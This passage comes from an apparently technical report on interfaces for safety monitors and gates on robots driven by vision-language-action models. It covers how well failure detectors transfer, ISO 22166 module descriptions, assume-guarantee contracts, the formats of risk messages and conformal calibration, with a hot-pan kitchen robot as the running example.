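| Nothing | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| π0 replaced by π0.5, same simulated tasks | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Simulation replaced by a real ALOHA robot | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model, robot and surroundings | 0.82 | Cannot run | 0.76 |

The second row matters most to anyone who maintains a robot, because π0.5 is the successor to π0 and this ordinary upgrade made SAFE no better than chance. In the last row, SAFE could not accept the new model's internal layer because it had a different size. That failure is safer because the operator notices it. Tri-Info's results are encouraging, but the real-robot data sets had only 60 to 120 runs each, and an accuracy of 0.70 is too low for a monitor that can stop the robot.

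Thresholds also fail to transfer. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) points out that the meaning of a failure score depends on the detector's training. One of the two SAFE designs keeps its score between 0 and 1, while the other adds up its outputs over the run. The developers set each threshold so that only a chosen share of successful runs would raise an alarm. On new tasks, the false alarm rate exceeded that share in three of five benchmarks.

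To study what happens when the surroundings change, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, reran the VLA with extra objects and reworded instructions, and used these runs to train and calibrate a SAFE detector. The detector's F1 score, which combines the share of failures it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, rose in all four comparisons. For π0 on a real arm, it rose from 0.41 to 0.54. However, more than half of those π0 runs failed, and a detector that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73. A more useful result for someone with a new robot is that a detector trained in simulation and calibrated on real runs did better than one trained on real runs, which cost more to collect.

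### What the buyer has to supply again

The table lists what a buyer would need for each module, judging by its design. Most of these moves remain untested.

| Module | Tested with | New robot or setting | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboGuard | One planner, one wheeled robot | Skill signatures, map, perhaps rules | Plans written as calls to the listed skills |
| Grounded Observer | Three social settings | Constraints and type of supervision | Proposals that the observer can evaluate |
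| AEGIS | π0.5 on Franka arms | Gripper size, camera calibration, workspace limits | Action format and scale |
| Filter by Brunke and colleagues | Operators and trained policies, one Franka arm | Arm geometry, joint limits, camera positions, 50 to 200 depth images of each scene | Conversion to joint velocities |
| KNOWS | π0.5 in simulation | Gripper size, camera calibration, an object detector trained on the local objects | Choice of attention head, action format |
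| SAFE | Three VLAs, with separate detectors | New threshold, retraining if the robot has its own copy of the model | Choice of features, retraining, new threshold |
| Tri-Info | Six models in simulation and on real arms | Successful runs for a new threshold | A compressed form of the model's features, fitted without failure labels |

The filters mainly need facts about the robot that its maker already has, so an agreed format can remove most of the work of moving a filter to another robot. The format can remove much less of the work of moving a detector, because somebody still has to record runs of the particular model.

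### Why VLAs output different actions

Developers choose an action format that suits their training recordings and their robots' controllers. In Park and colleagues' experiments, π0.5 outputs a chunk of small hand displacements and rotations, each with a gripper command. Hu and colleagues treat π0.5's outputs as hand velocities in simulation, but they control their real arm with joint velocities. Other models output target joint positions.

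Hand displacements are easier to share between robots because "two centimetres forward" can mean the same thing on arms with six and seven joints. Joint targets fit only one design of arm, but they determine where every part of it goes, including the elbow. Chunks of several actions compensate for slow models. For example, π0.5 takes 243 ms to produce a chunk on Park and colleagues' computer, but the arm needs a command every 50 ms. OpenVLA produces one action at a time, so a detector that compares overlapping chunks cannot be used with it.

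A translation layer between a VLA and an action gate needs to specify:

- whether a number stands for a position, a displacement or a velocity, and in which units
- whether directions refer to the robot's base, its hand or a camera, and how the format expresses rotations
- which gripper value means open
- how often the robot takes a new action, and how many actions of a chunk it carries out before it asks for the next one

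A message can be well formed even when one of these is wrong. In the AEGIS simulation, an action of 1 stands for a hand speed of 0.2 m/s, or 1 cm per command at 20 commands a second. If another robot's controller turns the same number into 0.4 m/s, the filter still calculates a movement of 1 cm, but the hand moves 2 cm and may hit the obstacle.

A correction also affects positions and displacements differently. Suppose a chunk moves the hand forward 1 cm per step, and a gate holds the hand still at the third step. With displacements, the hand then continues at the same speed and stops 1 cm short. With target positions, the fourth target is now 2 cm away, so the hand has to move at twice the intended speed to reach it. A gate that edits single actions must therefore recheck the rest of the chunk.

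Hand commands don't specify the elbow's position, and a seven-joint arm can usually keep its hand in one place with the elbow in many different positions. KNOWS receives only the hand command, and a separate controller chooses the joint movements afterwards, so the elbow sometimes hits things. Brunke and colleagues place their filter after the conversion to joint velocities, where it can also keep the arm from hitting itself or exceeding its joint limits. An action gate is better placed there, provided it has an accurate model of the arm.

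### Whether to expose the model's insides

A VLA's developer may not want to reveal its internal layers, and a robot maker doesn't want a module that stops working after every update. Both would prefer an interface that exposes only inputs and outputs. SAFE provides the main evidence for exposing internal layers too. Its better design averages about 80 on new tasks, against 74 for STAC-Single, which compares successive action chunks. These averages cover the three combinations of model and benchmark where both methods apply.

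SAFE's lead is uneven, though. On π0-FAST, it did worse than a method that draws ten sets of actions from the VLA and compares them. On π0, the spread among ten sampled gripper commands was a better warning than SAFE's score. Most of SAFE's advantage comes from the remaining benchmark. Its strongest practical advantage may be speed, since it adds less than 1 ms, while drawing ten samples makes π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

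*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) also reports that internal states gave better warning than disagreement between actions. But it cautions that the experiment did not test whether the camera images or other properties of the actions contain the same information.

Yang and colleagues measured the value of access more directly by running Tri-Info once with internal features and once with only the executed actions and the robot's own joint readings. On familiar models and tasks, the two versions were equally accurate, at 0.88. After a change of model or robot, the version with internal features averaged 0.87 and the version without them 0.79. The version without them still did far better on π0.5 than SAFE did after the same change of model (0.86 against 0.50), which suggests that how a detector uses internal features matters more than whether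 it has them.

Access to a VLA's internal features also makes a monitor less independent, since it may inherit the VLA's mistakes. Kim and colleagues want monitors to use explicit outputs such as plans and commands, and internal features only where the developer deliberately exposes them. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) gives a reason to allow both. It uses one detector for inconsistent changes of plan and another for unusual internal features, and they catch different failures. The plan detector could still raise the alarm when the internal features looked normal during a failure.

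A standard could let the VLA's developer read the internal features and publish only an agreed result. The object the hand is approaching would be a good candidate. KNOWS already extracts it in 0.8 ms and treats the whole scene as obstacles when the target is unclear. The developer would update the extraction with each new model, and other makers' filters would keep receiving the same field. Because the result comes from the model being supervised, a gate should treat it as unassured data.

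### Requirements for the interface

These experiments support six requirements:

1. The robot's maker supplies one machine-readable description of the body for all modules, with joint limits, the shapes of the arm and gripper, and camera calibration. The description carries a version number, so that a filter can reject old calibration data after someone moves a camera.

2. Every stream of actions comes with a complete statement of its format, including scale and coordinate frame. On robots that allow it, the action gate connects after the conversion to joint commands.

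3. Rules and constraints are data that the robot's owner can change without changing the module. Modules that judge behaviour over time also receive the history they need.

4. A module that depends on a particular model names the exact version, and the robot refuses to start the module with any other. Without this check, a detector like SAFE could go on sending plausible scores after an upgrade had made them worthless.

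5. A new module can run on the robot without authority while the installer records successful runs and sets its threshold. In the simplest form of this calibration, a limit of 5% on false alarms takes at least 19 successful runs, and a limit of 1% takes 99. They have to resemble the conditions in which the robot will work.

6. A module can connect using only the model's inputs and outputs and the robot's own sensor readings. Internal features are an optional extra, and a supplier whose module uses them reports its accuracy with and without them, as Yang and colleagues did.

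## Writing the description that comes with each module

Several of these requirements, such as naming the exact model a module depends on, only work if the module's maker provides the information in a form that software can read. The closest existing standard for such descriptions is ISO 22166, a series on modular service robots from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The series does not formally cover factory arms, although ISO notes that makers in other fields can use the same principles.

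### What ISO 22166 already covers

Part 1, ISO's *Robotics — Modularity for service robots* (2021), gives the general requirements. ISO explains there that modules are virtually impossible to replace or reuse when upgrading a robot because each manufacturer has its own architecture. Part 201, ISO's *Robotics — Modularity for service robots* (2024), defines a common information model, a template that makers of any hardware or software module can fill in. Part 202, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), adapts the template to software and presents the result as a digital datasheet.

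None of the three is a safety standard. ISO states this in Parts 1 and 202, and Part 201 is meant only to help make modules that can be connected, combined and reused. A module with a complete ISO 22166 description may still be dangerous. For safety requirements, Part 1 refers to other standards, such as ISO 13482 for personal care robots, and gives guidance on applying them to single modules.

The template has nine classes of information besides the names of the module and its manufacturer. The table shows them filled in for the vision-language monitor on the hypothetical kitchen robot.

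| Class | Required for software in Part 202? | Entry for the kitchen monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Module ID | Yes | A 31-byte identifier, plus one byte to tell running copies apart |
| Properties | Yes | Operating system, compiler, timing, warning threshold |
| Inputs and outputs | Yes, unless it has services | Camera images in, "risk" out |
| Status | Yes | "Executing" |
| Services | Yes, unless it has inputs or outputs | A call that asks for a check of one particular plan |
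| Infrastructure | Yes | ROS 2, Ethernet |
| Safety and security | No | No performance level, security level 1 |
| Modelling | No | A simulated monitor for use during design |
| Executable form | Yes | The program file |

The timing entries leave out information that a gate's designer needs for safety. For a module that runs whenever a new picture arrives, the description includes a deadline in microseconds and a separate entry for whether the module must meet hard real-time requirements. The kitchen monitor's maker would enter 1,500,000 and "false". The designer then knows how long an answer should take, but not the longest it could take. The entry for "risk" gives only the output's name and data type. The meaning of a value such as 0.6 belongs in the message definitions.

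ROS 2, the middleware in the table, is open-source software that carries messages between the programs on a robot. Programs send continuous data through named channels called topics and make single requests through services. An annex to Part 202 gives optional guidance on mapping the information model to ROS 2. In *A Method of Mapping Between Information Model and ROS*, 유 and 박 (2023) mapped an earlier version of the model. Topics became input and output variables, and ROS services went into the class for services. To test the mapping, they wrote an example description, generated skeleton code from it, ran the code and compared the results with the description. This suggests that software can produce much of the code that connects a module to a robot. However, they first had to fill gaps in how the model expressed data types, and the test covered names and types but not whether two makers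 mean the same thing by them.

### A fixed description in a changing kitchen

ISO requires the maker to supply the description as a file that nobody may modify while the module runs. This rule is good for safety because a gate that reads the file at start-up can rely on it afterwards. Part 202 also lets a maker mark individual properties as changeable during operation. The two rules are compatible if the file includes a starting value for each such property and marks the value as changeable.

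The maker should mark every setting that a guarantee depends on as immutable. Suppose the maker measured the monitor's miss rate with a warning threshold of 0.5, and an installer later raises the threshold to 0.8 because the cook complains about nuisance alarms. The file still lists the old miss rate, but the monitor now stays silent in scenes where it used to warn. If the threshold were immutable, the installer would have to stop the monitor and restart it with a new description and newly measured rates.

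Anything that changes from minute to minute has to go into the module's status or its outputs. Part 202 has five status values: created, idle, executing, destructed and error. None of them fits a module that is running outside its operating conditions. For example, if the cook turns off the ceiling light and works by the lamp over the stove, the kitchen may become too dark for the monitor. The status "executing" would be true, but the gate would keep using the monitor's output. "Error" suggests a crash, so the robot might restart the monitor, which would not fix the lighting.

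The status also includes an error number from POSIX, a standard for operating systems. One of the examples in Part 202, "Precondition not met", is close to "outside the operating conditions", but one maker might use it for a dark kitchen and another for an unplugged camera. Makers may also define their own numbers, in which case a gate would need a separate list for every supplier. A better solution is a required output with three values: inside the operating conditions, outside them, and unknown. The third value is necessary because a monitor cannot always tell whether the conditions are met.

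### What the safety entry leaves out

The safety entry has two grades, which ISO explains in the final draft of Part 201 of *Robotics — Modularity for service robots* (2023). One is a performance level, from a (lowest) to e (highest), for how reliably the module performs its safety function. The other is a security level from 0 to 4, where 0 means no security measures. If a module has several safety functions, its maker must still give one performance level for the whole module, so a buyer can't see which function is least reliable.

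This entry is mandatory for software modules in the final draft of Part 201 but optional in Part 202. Anyone relying on the stricter rule should check it against the published edition of Part 201. For now, the maker of a software module can follow Part 202 and leave the entry blank. A blank could mean that the module has no safety function or that nobody assessed the one it has. A common interface should require the entry and offer "none claimed" as an answer. The kitchen monitor's maker would have to choose that answer, because monitors built on foundation models still lack the evidence to support a claim.

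Makers of conventional safety devices already have a more detailed template, the Industrial Digital Twin Association's *Functional safety for safety-relevant devices* (2022). It has fields for the safety integrity level, the performance level, the frequency of dangerous failures and the operating limits within which these values hold. It rightly ties the values to limits, but the limits cover only voltage, current and wear, with one free-text field for everything else. The OPC Foundation's *PtSafetyFunctionsAttributesType ObjectType Definition*, part of an industrial data standard, also has fields for both levels but does not allow manufacturers to add their own values.

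Such a template doesn't suit the kitchen monitor because it includes a failure frequency. IDTA gives the example of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. Suppose the monitor's program never crashes but overlooks 6% of hazards. In a kitchen with one hazard every ten hours, it would miss one about every 170 hours, and in a busier kitchen it would miss them more often. The maker can't state an hourly frequency without knowing how often hazards occur in the kitchen, but it can state what share of them the monitor misses on a known set of test scenes.

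### Assumptions, guarantees and parts built for an unknown robot

An assume-guarantee contract formally ties a module's promise to its conditions. It is a pair (*A*, *G*), meaning that the module delivers the guarantee *G* as long as its surroundings satisfy the assumption *A*. For the kitchen monitor, *A* might be that the light is at least 100 lux and each picture is less than 0.2 s old when it arrives, and *G* might be an answer within 2.5 s. Before connecting two modules, an engineer checks that the guarantee of one satisfies the assumption of the other. If a gate assumes that warnings arrive within 1 s, the monitor's 2.5 s is too slow, and a software tool can find the mismatch by comparing the two descriptions.

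The same method shows when one module can replace another. A module with the contract (*A*′, *G*′) can take the place of one with (*A*, *G*) if

*A* ⇒ *A*′ and *G*′ ⇒ *G*

A replacement module must work wherever the old one worked and guarantee at least as much. A faster monitor that responds within 1 s but needs 300 lux does not qualify, because the old monitor's lighting assumption allowed a kitchen lit at 150 lux.

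A contract guarantees nothing once its assumption fails, which is a problem for a safety module. The maker can add a second contract with a weaker assumption. For example, as long as the monitor has power and a working clock, it reports every 2.5 s whether it is inside its operating conditions. If the kitchen is too dark, the gate still receives a report that the monitor is outside those conditions, even though the monitor no longer guarantees anything about pans.

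The car industry has a similar procedure for parts whose makers do not know which vehicle will use them. The standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), calls such a part a safety element out of context, and its guidelines include an example for a software component. The practice is common. The chip maker Renesas, for example, reports that it develops most of its safety products this way.

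ZVEI's *Best Practice Guideline*, from the German electrical industry's association, describes the procedure for software. The supplier assumes a set of safety requirements, gives each an integrity level and develops the part to meet them. It also lists its assumptions of use, which are the conditions that the customer has to ensure. Both lists go into a safety manual. Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), by a testing and certification company, adds that the supplier's documents include safety analyses and a validation of the part in its assumed context. The integrator, the company that builds the part into a vehicle, then has to:

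1. check that the assumed safety requirements match those of the actual vehicle
2. make sure that the assumptions of use hold
3. reject the part or add other safety measures if either check fails
4. meet any remaining safety requirements by other means
5. follow the safety manual and justify every departure from it

Suppliers put the integrator's duty in writing. For example, Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, from a component manual, requires the integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption of use.

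Even the first check would be worthwhile for the kitchen robot. The monitor's supplier may have assumed that the monitor must warn when the robot carries something hot near a person. The robot's maker may also need a warning when a child reaches for a pot the robot isn't touching. The monitor could meet every requirement it was built for and still miss this hazard.

The second check is harder for a robot than for a car. A carmaker chooses the voltage and wiring around a chip and can confirm them before it sells the car. A robot's maker does not know what its customers' kitchens are like, and the light in them changes every evening. A module description therefore has to state who or what checks each assumption, and some checks have to continue while the robot works. Even an integrator who confirms every assumption has no reason to rely on a monitor if the supplier cannot show that it meets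 the assumed requirements.

### A sample description for the kitchen monitor

The sample below adds the missing fields. All names and values are invented. Part 202 accepts properties in JSON, so a maker could attach these fields to an ISO description today. However, other companies' software could use them only if everyone agreed on the names and units.

```json
{
  "operating_conditions": [
    {"quantity": "light_lux", "min": 100, "checked_by": "robot"},
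    {"quantity": "camera_height_m", "min": 1.1, "max": 1.5,
     "checked_by": "installer"},
    {"quantity": "youngest_person_years", "min": 12,
     "checked_by": "nobody"}
  ],
  "error_rates": {
    "test_set": "Sample Kitchens 1",
    "clips_with_hazard": 1000,
    "clips_without_hazard": 4000,
    "warning_threshold": 0.5,
    "missed_hazards": 0.06,
    "false_alarms": 0.02
  },
  "model_version": "Sample Monitor 3.2",
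  "output_assurance": {"risk": "unassured"},
  "latency_s": {"usual": 1.5, "worst_case": 2.5,
    "computer": "Sample Board B, no other programs running"},
  "training_lineage": {
    "base_model": "Sample VLM 8B",
    "safety_data": "Sample Home Hazards 2"
  }
}
```

The operating conditions that matter most are often the hardest to measure. A robot can estimate the light from its camera images, but it would need another learned model to estimate people's ages. A long list of conditions also lets the supplier point to a breached condition after almost any accident. The "checked_by" entry limits this problem. When the robot's maker reads "nobody" next to the age limit, the maker knows it must add a check or keep the robot out of homes with young children.

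The error rates are easy to misread. A monitor that checks the scene every 1.5 s makes 2,400 checks an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 2% means 48 false alarms an hour if the customer's kitchen resembles the test clips. That is far too many for a monitor that can stop the robot. A supplier can also choose an easy test set, and buyers cannot compare two monitors tested on different sets. A shared public test set would solve that problem until developers started training on it. The field is still worth requiring, because an outside laboratory can check a named test set and a number of clips during conformance testing.

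Naming the exact model version creates work because every update needs a new description and new measurements. Some suppliers cannot name the version because their monitor sends its pictures to another company's model over the internet, and that company may change the model without changing its name. These suppliers should enter "not fixed", and the robot should then not start the monitor, even if customers find that annoying.

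Whether an output is assured depends partly on the robot. The evidence behind a distance reading may satisfy the ASTM standard on a slow vacuum cleaner but not on an arm that carries hot oil. A supplier who marks an output "assured" should have to name the level of rigour and the evidence, because the label alone would be easy to misuse. The integrator should still decide whether they are sufficient. If the description has no such entry for an output, the robot should treat that output as unassured.

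The worst-case latency holds only for the computer and workload in the description. Unless the software cuts off late answers, it may also be only the longest delay the supplier observed. How to bound the delay belongs in the rules on deadlines. A gate's designer still needs the number, because the kitchen robot travels 2 m in 2.5 s at full speed.

Suppliers will probably resist disclosing the training lineage more than any other field, because it reveals trade secrets. Many also don't know what went into the base model they started from. Lineage is only indirect evidence that two models will make the same mistakes, since models with separate histories may both overlook a glass door. Kim and colleagues call for metrics of statistical dependence or the risk of shared failures.

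A simple measure is the number of mistakes that two models share. Suppose the robot's planner misjudges 100 of the 1,000 hazardous clips and the monitor misses 60. If their mistakes were independent, the monitor would miss about six of the planner's 100 and catch the other 94. If both fail on the same 40 clips, the monitor catches only 60 of the 100. This number depends on both models, so the monitor's supplier cannot put it in the description in advance. The robot's maker has to run both models on the same clips and repeat the test when either model changes.

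## Defining the messages that carry risk and uncertainty

A module description doesn't change while the module runs, so monitors have to send messages to report changes such as a child walking into the kitchen. Kim and colleagues want these messages to be in a form that gates can act on directly, which they call representation alignment. This requires makers to agree on what each message contains and means.

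### What a risk message has to fix

The table uses a warning about a hot pan as its example.

| The message fixes | Entry for the hot pan | Possible result if two makers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Probability that the child touches the pan | The gate treats a measure of unfamiliarity as a probability |
| Period | The next 2 s | A risk per second looks small next to a risk per hour |
| Unit | Metres | A radius of 100 cm becomes 100 m, and the robot never moves |
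| Coordinate frame | Map of the kitchen | The gate protects a spot that moves along with the robot |
| Time of validity | From the moment the camera took the picture | The gate protects a place the child has already left |
| Hazard | Burn, from the pan in the left gripper | The gate restricts the wrong arm |
| Person concerned | Tracked person 4, a child | The gate counts one child as two |
| Condition | The robot continues with its current plan | Nobody can tell whether the probability was right |

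The condition attached to a risk estimate is easy to overlook. Suppose the monitor sends a contact probability of 0.6, the gate brakes, and the child never touches the pan. The estimate may have been correct if it assumed the robot would carry on, but it was probably too high if it already allowed for the gate's braking.

Robot software already has conventions for some of what these messages need. ROS recommends metres, seconds and radians, and its standard message header contains a time stamp and the name of a coordinate frame. A ROS message for an object's position can also include a covariance matrix, which describes how far off the estimate may be in each direction. But the score that comes with a recognised object in ROS may be either a probability or a "confidence value", and the format doesn't specify which.

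Coordinate errors can be less obvious than a mix-up of metres and centimetres. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) shows a robot model that marks objects in a picture with points such as [376, 703]. The first number is the vertical position and the second the horizontal one, each on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so this point lies towards the upper right. A program that reads the horizontal position first would place it towards the lower left. The two numbers also don't give the object's distance, which a gate needs.

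### Four ways to send the same risk

| Form | Message about the pan | What a gate can do with it | What makers have to agree on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 0.6 | Stop, or slow down everywhere, above a threshold | The event, period and condition |
| Labelled hazard | "Burn, severe, child" | Choose a prepared response to that hazard | A vocabulary of hazards |
| Region in space | A circle of 1.0 m around the child | Steer around the region, or slow down near it | Coordinates, time and how certain the region is |
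| Full constraint | Keep the pan 1.0 m from every person until it is below 50 °C | Apply the rule to people who come in later, and drop it once the pan has cooled | A language for rules, and a way to measure each term |

A labelled hazard can be more informative than a score but still omit information the gate needs. In a Google DeepMind example, one of the company's models analyses a video of a child near an electrical outlet, identifies the risk as "Electric shock" and puts the last possible moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds. That time is relative to the start of the clip, so a working robot would need a shared clock to use it. The gate would also need the child's position before it could move an arm between the child and the outlet.

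A full constraint gives the gate the most information, but the gate must be able to enforce it. A gate without a temperature sensor can't detect when the pan has cooled below 50 °C, so it should reject a constraint that depends on that temperature and report the reason. A monitor that receives no rejection may operate as if the gate were enforcing the rule.

Single scores remain useful for risks that have no location. If grease covers the camera lens, the whole scene is uncertain, and slowing down everywhere is sensible. But when a monitor has information about location, a single score discards it. Kim and colleagues return to the VLA that has to pick up a red cup beside a glass vase. The spread of the model's output probabilities shows uncertainty about which object to take. If the gate receives this uncertainty as a single score, it can only carry on as normal or fall back. They suggest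 using the model's attention to locate the source of the uncertainty in the image, and converting this into a map of risk in the workspace, so that the gate slows the arm only near the doubtful objects. They have not tested the idea, and if the VLA were confidently wrong about the cup, the map would show no warning.

### The hot pan and the child

The hot-pan case shows why the form of the message matters. If the decision gate has only the fixed rule "hot object near child", it rejects the plan when the child walks towards the robot's path. The robot then stops mid-movement, still holding the pan, while the child keeps approaching.

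In the version Kim and colleagues prefer, the monitor sends the 1.0 m keep-out region, which moves with the child. The decision gate lets the robot continue as long as the action gate can keep it out of the region. The robot slows down, takes a wider route and puts the pan down farther from the child.

In the kitchen example, suppose the planned route would bring the pan within 0.6 m of the child. A region of 0.3 m is enough to prevent a collision and allows this route, but a small child can reach about half a metre and could touch the pan by leaning forward. A region of 1.0 m moves the route 0.4 m farther away. If the kitchen is too narrow for that, the action gate reports that it can't comply, and the decision gate has to reject the plan or ask somebody for help.

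Kim and colleagues offer the two radii as examples and do not derive them. A pan of hot oil might need more than 1.0 m because it can splash, while an empty pan might need less. The makers also have to agree on where the distance starts and ends. The monitor's distance may be the gap between the child's body and the pan, while the gate measures from the centre of the child to the centre of the robot's base. A pan held 0.6 m in front of the base's centre can then come within 0.4 m of the child's centre when the gate measures 1.0 m.

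Timing causes a bigger problem. The kitchen robot's vision-language monitor takes 1.5 s to answer, and a child walking at 1 m/s covers 1.5 m in that time. A region drawn around the child's position in the monitor's image would no longer contain the child. The monitor should therefore send the information that changes slowly, as a constraint that this pan is hot and must stay 1.0 m from any child. A faster person tracker, perhaps one based on the laser scanner, supplies the child's position, and the gate combines it with the constraint. At that walking speed, even a position that is 0.2 s old adds 0.2 m to the radius. The rules on deadlines determine how long a message may remain in use.

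### The cost of losing direction

Cameras often estimate an object's direction much better than its distance. Suppose the kitchen robot looks down a passage at a person, and the standard deviation of the position error is 0.3 m along the line of sight and 0.05 m across it. A margin of two standard deviations ("two sigma") is then 0.6 m along the line and 0.1 m across it. In a direction at an angle *θ* to the line of sight, the margin is

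2 × √(0.3² cos²*θ* + 0.05² sin²*θ*)

which gives 0.43 m at 45°. If the monitor sends only one number for the error, the gate has to assume the worst in every direction and keep 0.6 m all round.

The difference determines whether the robot can get past the person. If we treat both as circles with a radius of 0.25 m, a robot with the full information has to keep its centre 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.6 m to the side of the person's estimated position. A robot with only a single number has to stay 1.1 m away. If the passage leaves room for 0.9 m, the first robot drives by and the second waits until the person moves. The warehouse example from Kim and colleagues shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In poor light, the gate keeps the gripper 8 cm from an object in the uncertain direction and only 2 cm in the other.

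Richer messages can also be misread with worse results. If the gate uses the wrong coordinate frame and turns the ellipse by 90°, it keeps a margin of only 0.1 m in the direction where the standard deviation is 0.3 m. With normally distributed errors, the true position would then fall within the margin in that direction about 26% of the time, instead of 95%. A gate that received a single number would have handled the passage less well, but it could not have made this mistake.

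The probability that a "two sigma" region contains the true position depends on the number of dimensions. In one dimension, two standard deviations cover about 95% of errors. An ellipse drawn at two standard deviations on the floor contains the true position only about 86% of the time, and an ellipsoid in three dimensions about 74%. To reach 95% on the floor, the ellipse must extend to 2.45 standard deviations, which gives margins of 0.73 m and 0.12 m. A standard should require the monitor to report the probability that the region contains the person, so that the gate doesn't have to infer it from the number of standard deviations.

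### Calibration and conformal prediction

A monitor's probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the event happens. When a calibrated monitor sends a contact probability of 0.2, contact follows about one time in five if nothing intervenes. A working gate prevents many of these contacts, so the developer has to check calibration on recordings, in simulation, or while the monitor runs but cannot trigger interventions.

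Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. If contact follows in 2% of all scenes, a monitor that always sends 0.02 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the gate distinguish dangerous scenes from harmless ones. Foundation models' uncertainty estimates are often poorly calibrated too, and Kim and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of VLAs and vision-language models in unfamiliar conditions.

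Conformal prediction avoids relying on the model's own probabilities. It produces a set, such as a region of the floor or a list of possible objects, that contains the right answer with a stated probability. For the person tracker on the kitchen robot, the simplest version works like this:

1. The installer records 99 scenes in which the person's true position is known, for instance from marks on the floor, and calculates the tracker's error in each.
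2. The software sorts the errors. For a probability of 90% it takes the 90th smallest, say 0.4 m.
3. From then on, the tracker sends a circle with a radius of 0.4 m around each estimated position.

The new scene's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking with the 99 recorded errors, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with *n* recorded scenes and a permitted failure rate *α*, the software takes the error at place (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. The errors needn't follow a normal distribution, and the tracker needn't be good, since a bad tracker gets a larger circle. To make the margin depend on direction, the installer can first divide each error by the tracker's expected spread in that direction. If the 90th smallest result is 2.6, the circle becomes an ellipse with margins of 2.6 × 0.3 = 0.78 m and 2.6 × 0.05 = 0.13 m.

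Decision gates can also use conformal prediction. For example, a planner told to put "the bowl" in the microwave may find a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the set of likely meanings contains only the plastic bowl, the robot goes ahead. If it contains both, the robot asks which one to use. Kim and colleagues include conformal prediction among the monitors for a household robot that follows spoken or written instructions.

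The guarantee assumes that the new scene and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The guarantee no longer holds once the cook changes the lighting, the supplier updates the tracker, or a toddler appears in a kitchen where the installer recorded only adults. The robot can also cause such a change, because people walk differently around it once it starts to give way to them.

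Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average. If a fifth of the people are children, the circle could contain adults 98% of the time and children only 58% of the time and still average 90%. The developer can calibrate separately for children, but this requires many more recordings of children. The probability also applies to one scene at a time. Over ten independent scenes, the chance that every circle contains the person is only about 35%. Successive camera frames of one scene are not independent, so if the tracker gets a child's position wrong in one frame, the error may persist for the whole encounter.

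The method cannot reach very small failure rates in practice because it needs at least 1/*α* − 1 recorded scenes, or 999 for a failure rate of one in a thousand and 999,999 for one in a million. A conformal region can therefore make a gate stricter or more precise, but the assured parts still need limits that do not depend on it. The message should include the stated probability and whether it applies to a frame, a scene or a whole task, and the module description should name the recordings on which that probability is based.

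### What carmakers agreed on in IEEE 2846

A gate can also use a limit instead of a probability, such as the fastest a child might reasonably run. IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022) standardises limits of this kind for automated driving. It sets out which assumptions about other road users a car's safety models must include. The working group's overview (IEEE, 2022) defines "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour as technically possible and having "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

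The standard goes through common driving situations and names the quantities that need a limit in each. For a car following another car, the only such quantity is how hard the car in front may brake. When a pedestrian crosses the road, the quantities include the pedestrian's speed, how quickly they can change direction and how long they take to react. The standard mostly leaves the values open. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) points out that regulators or manufacturers have to refine the assumptions, and that it is unclear how these assumptions should depend on the car's operating conditions.

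Finding the values is hard because the largest value in a small data set is a poor guide to the largest that can occur. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, took theirs from almost three hours of drone recordings on a university campus in Aachen. The hardest braking they found in a car ahead was about 2 m/s². German rules, according to IEEE, let a carmaker assume up to 10 m/s². From 10 m/s, a car stops within 25 m at 2 m/s² and within 5 m at 10 m/s², so a car using the campus value could follow much too closely.

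The working group's literature review found pedestrian speeds averaging 1.5 m/s at one crosswalk, a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing elsewhere, and 12.4 m/s for running, about the top speed of a world-record sprinter. If a person's reported position is 0.2 s old, these speeds add 0.3 m, 0.9 m and 2.5 m to the keep-out region. With 2.5 m added, the kitchen robot would hardly ever move.

A robot standard could copy the approach by fixing the list of quantities and leaving the values to profiles for homes, hospitals or warehouses. A message would then name the profile whose values the monitor used. However, the driving standard covers only how other road users move, so it has no quantities for hazards such as a hot pan. IEEE's *WG*, the working group's page, also puts errors in perception and prediction out of scope, which are the reason a robot needs messages about uncertainty.

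### How far makers can share a hazard vocabulary

An ontology is a formal vocabulary that also records how its terms relate, so that software can draw conclusions from them. If "child" is a kind of "person", a rule that protects persons from hot objects also protects children, without a second rule. The 2015 standard IEEE 1872 provides a core ontology for robotics, with terms for robots, their parts and their positions. It helps two makers mean the same thing by "position", but it has no vocabulary of household hazards. An ontology also can't ensure that two monitors apply its terms alike. One may label a pan hot at 45 °C and the other at 60 °C. "Hot" can be given a measurable definition, because ISO 13732-1 lists burn thresholds by material and length of contact, but no such threshold exists for "fragile" or "within a toddler's reach".

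ASIMOV, a series of safety benchmarks from Google DeepMind, offers material for the missing part. The first version, described in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), includes "constitutions", sets of rules in ordinary language that a model writes from examples of undesirable situations and then amends. These rules suit a planner that reads language but are less suitable as an interface, because two makers' models may interpret the same sentence differently, and an action gate can't enforce a sentence until something converts it into distances, speeds or forces.

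The second version is closer to a vocabulary, because it gives makers a set of labels tied to real accidents. Jindal and colleagues started with injury reports from about 100 American hospitals, collected in a national database that has codes for diagnoses such as burns and poisoning. They turned the reports into short scenarios, such as a three-year-old with one of his grandmother's pills in his mouth. Five people then judged the most likely injury, its severity (none, minor, moderate or severe) and whether a proposed action would eliminate, reduce, increase or not affect the risk.

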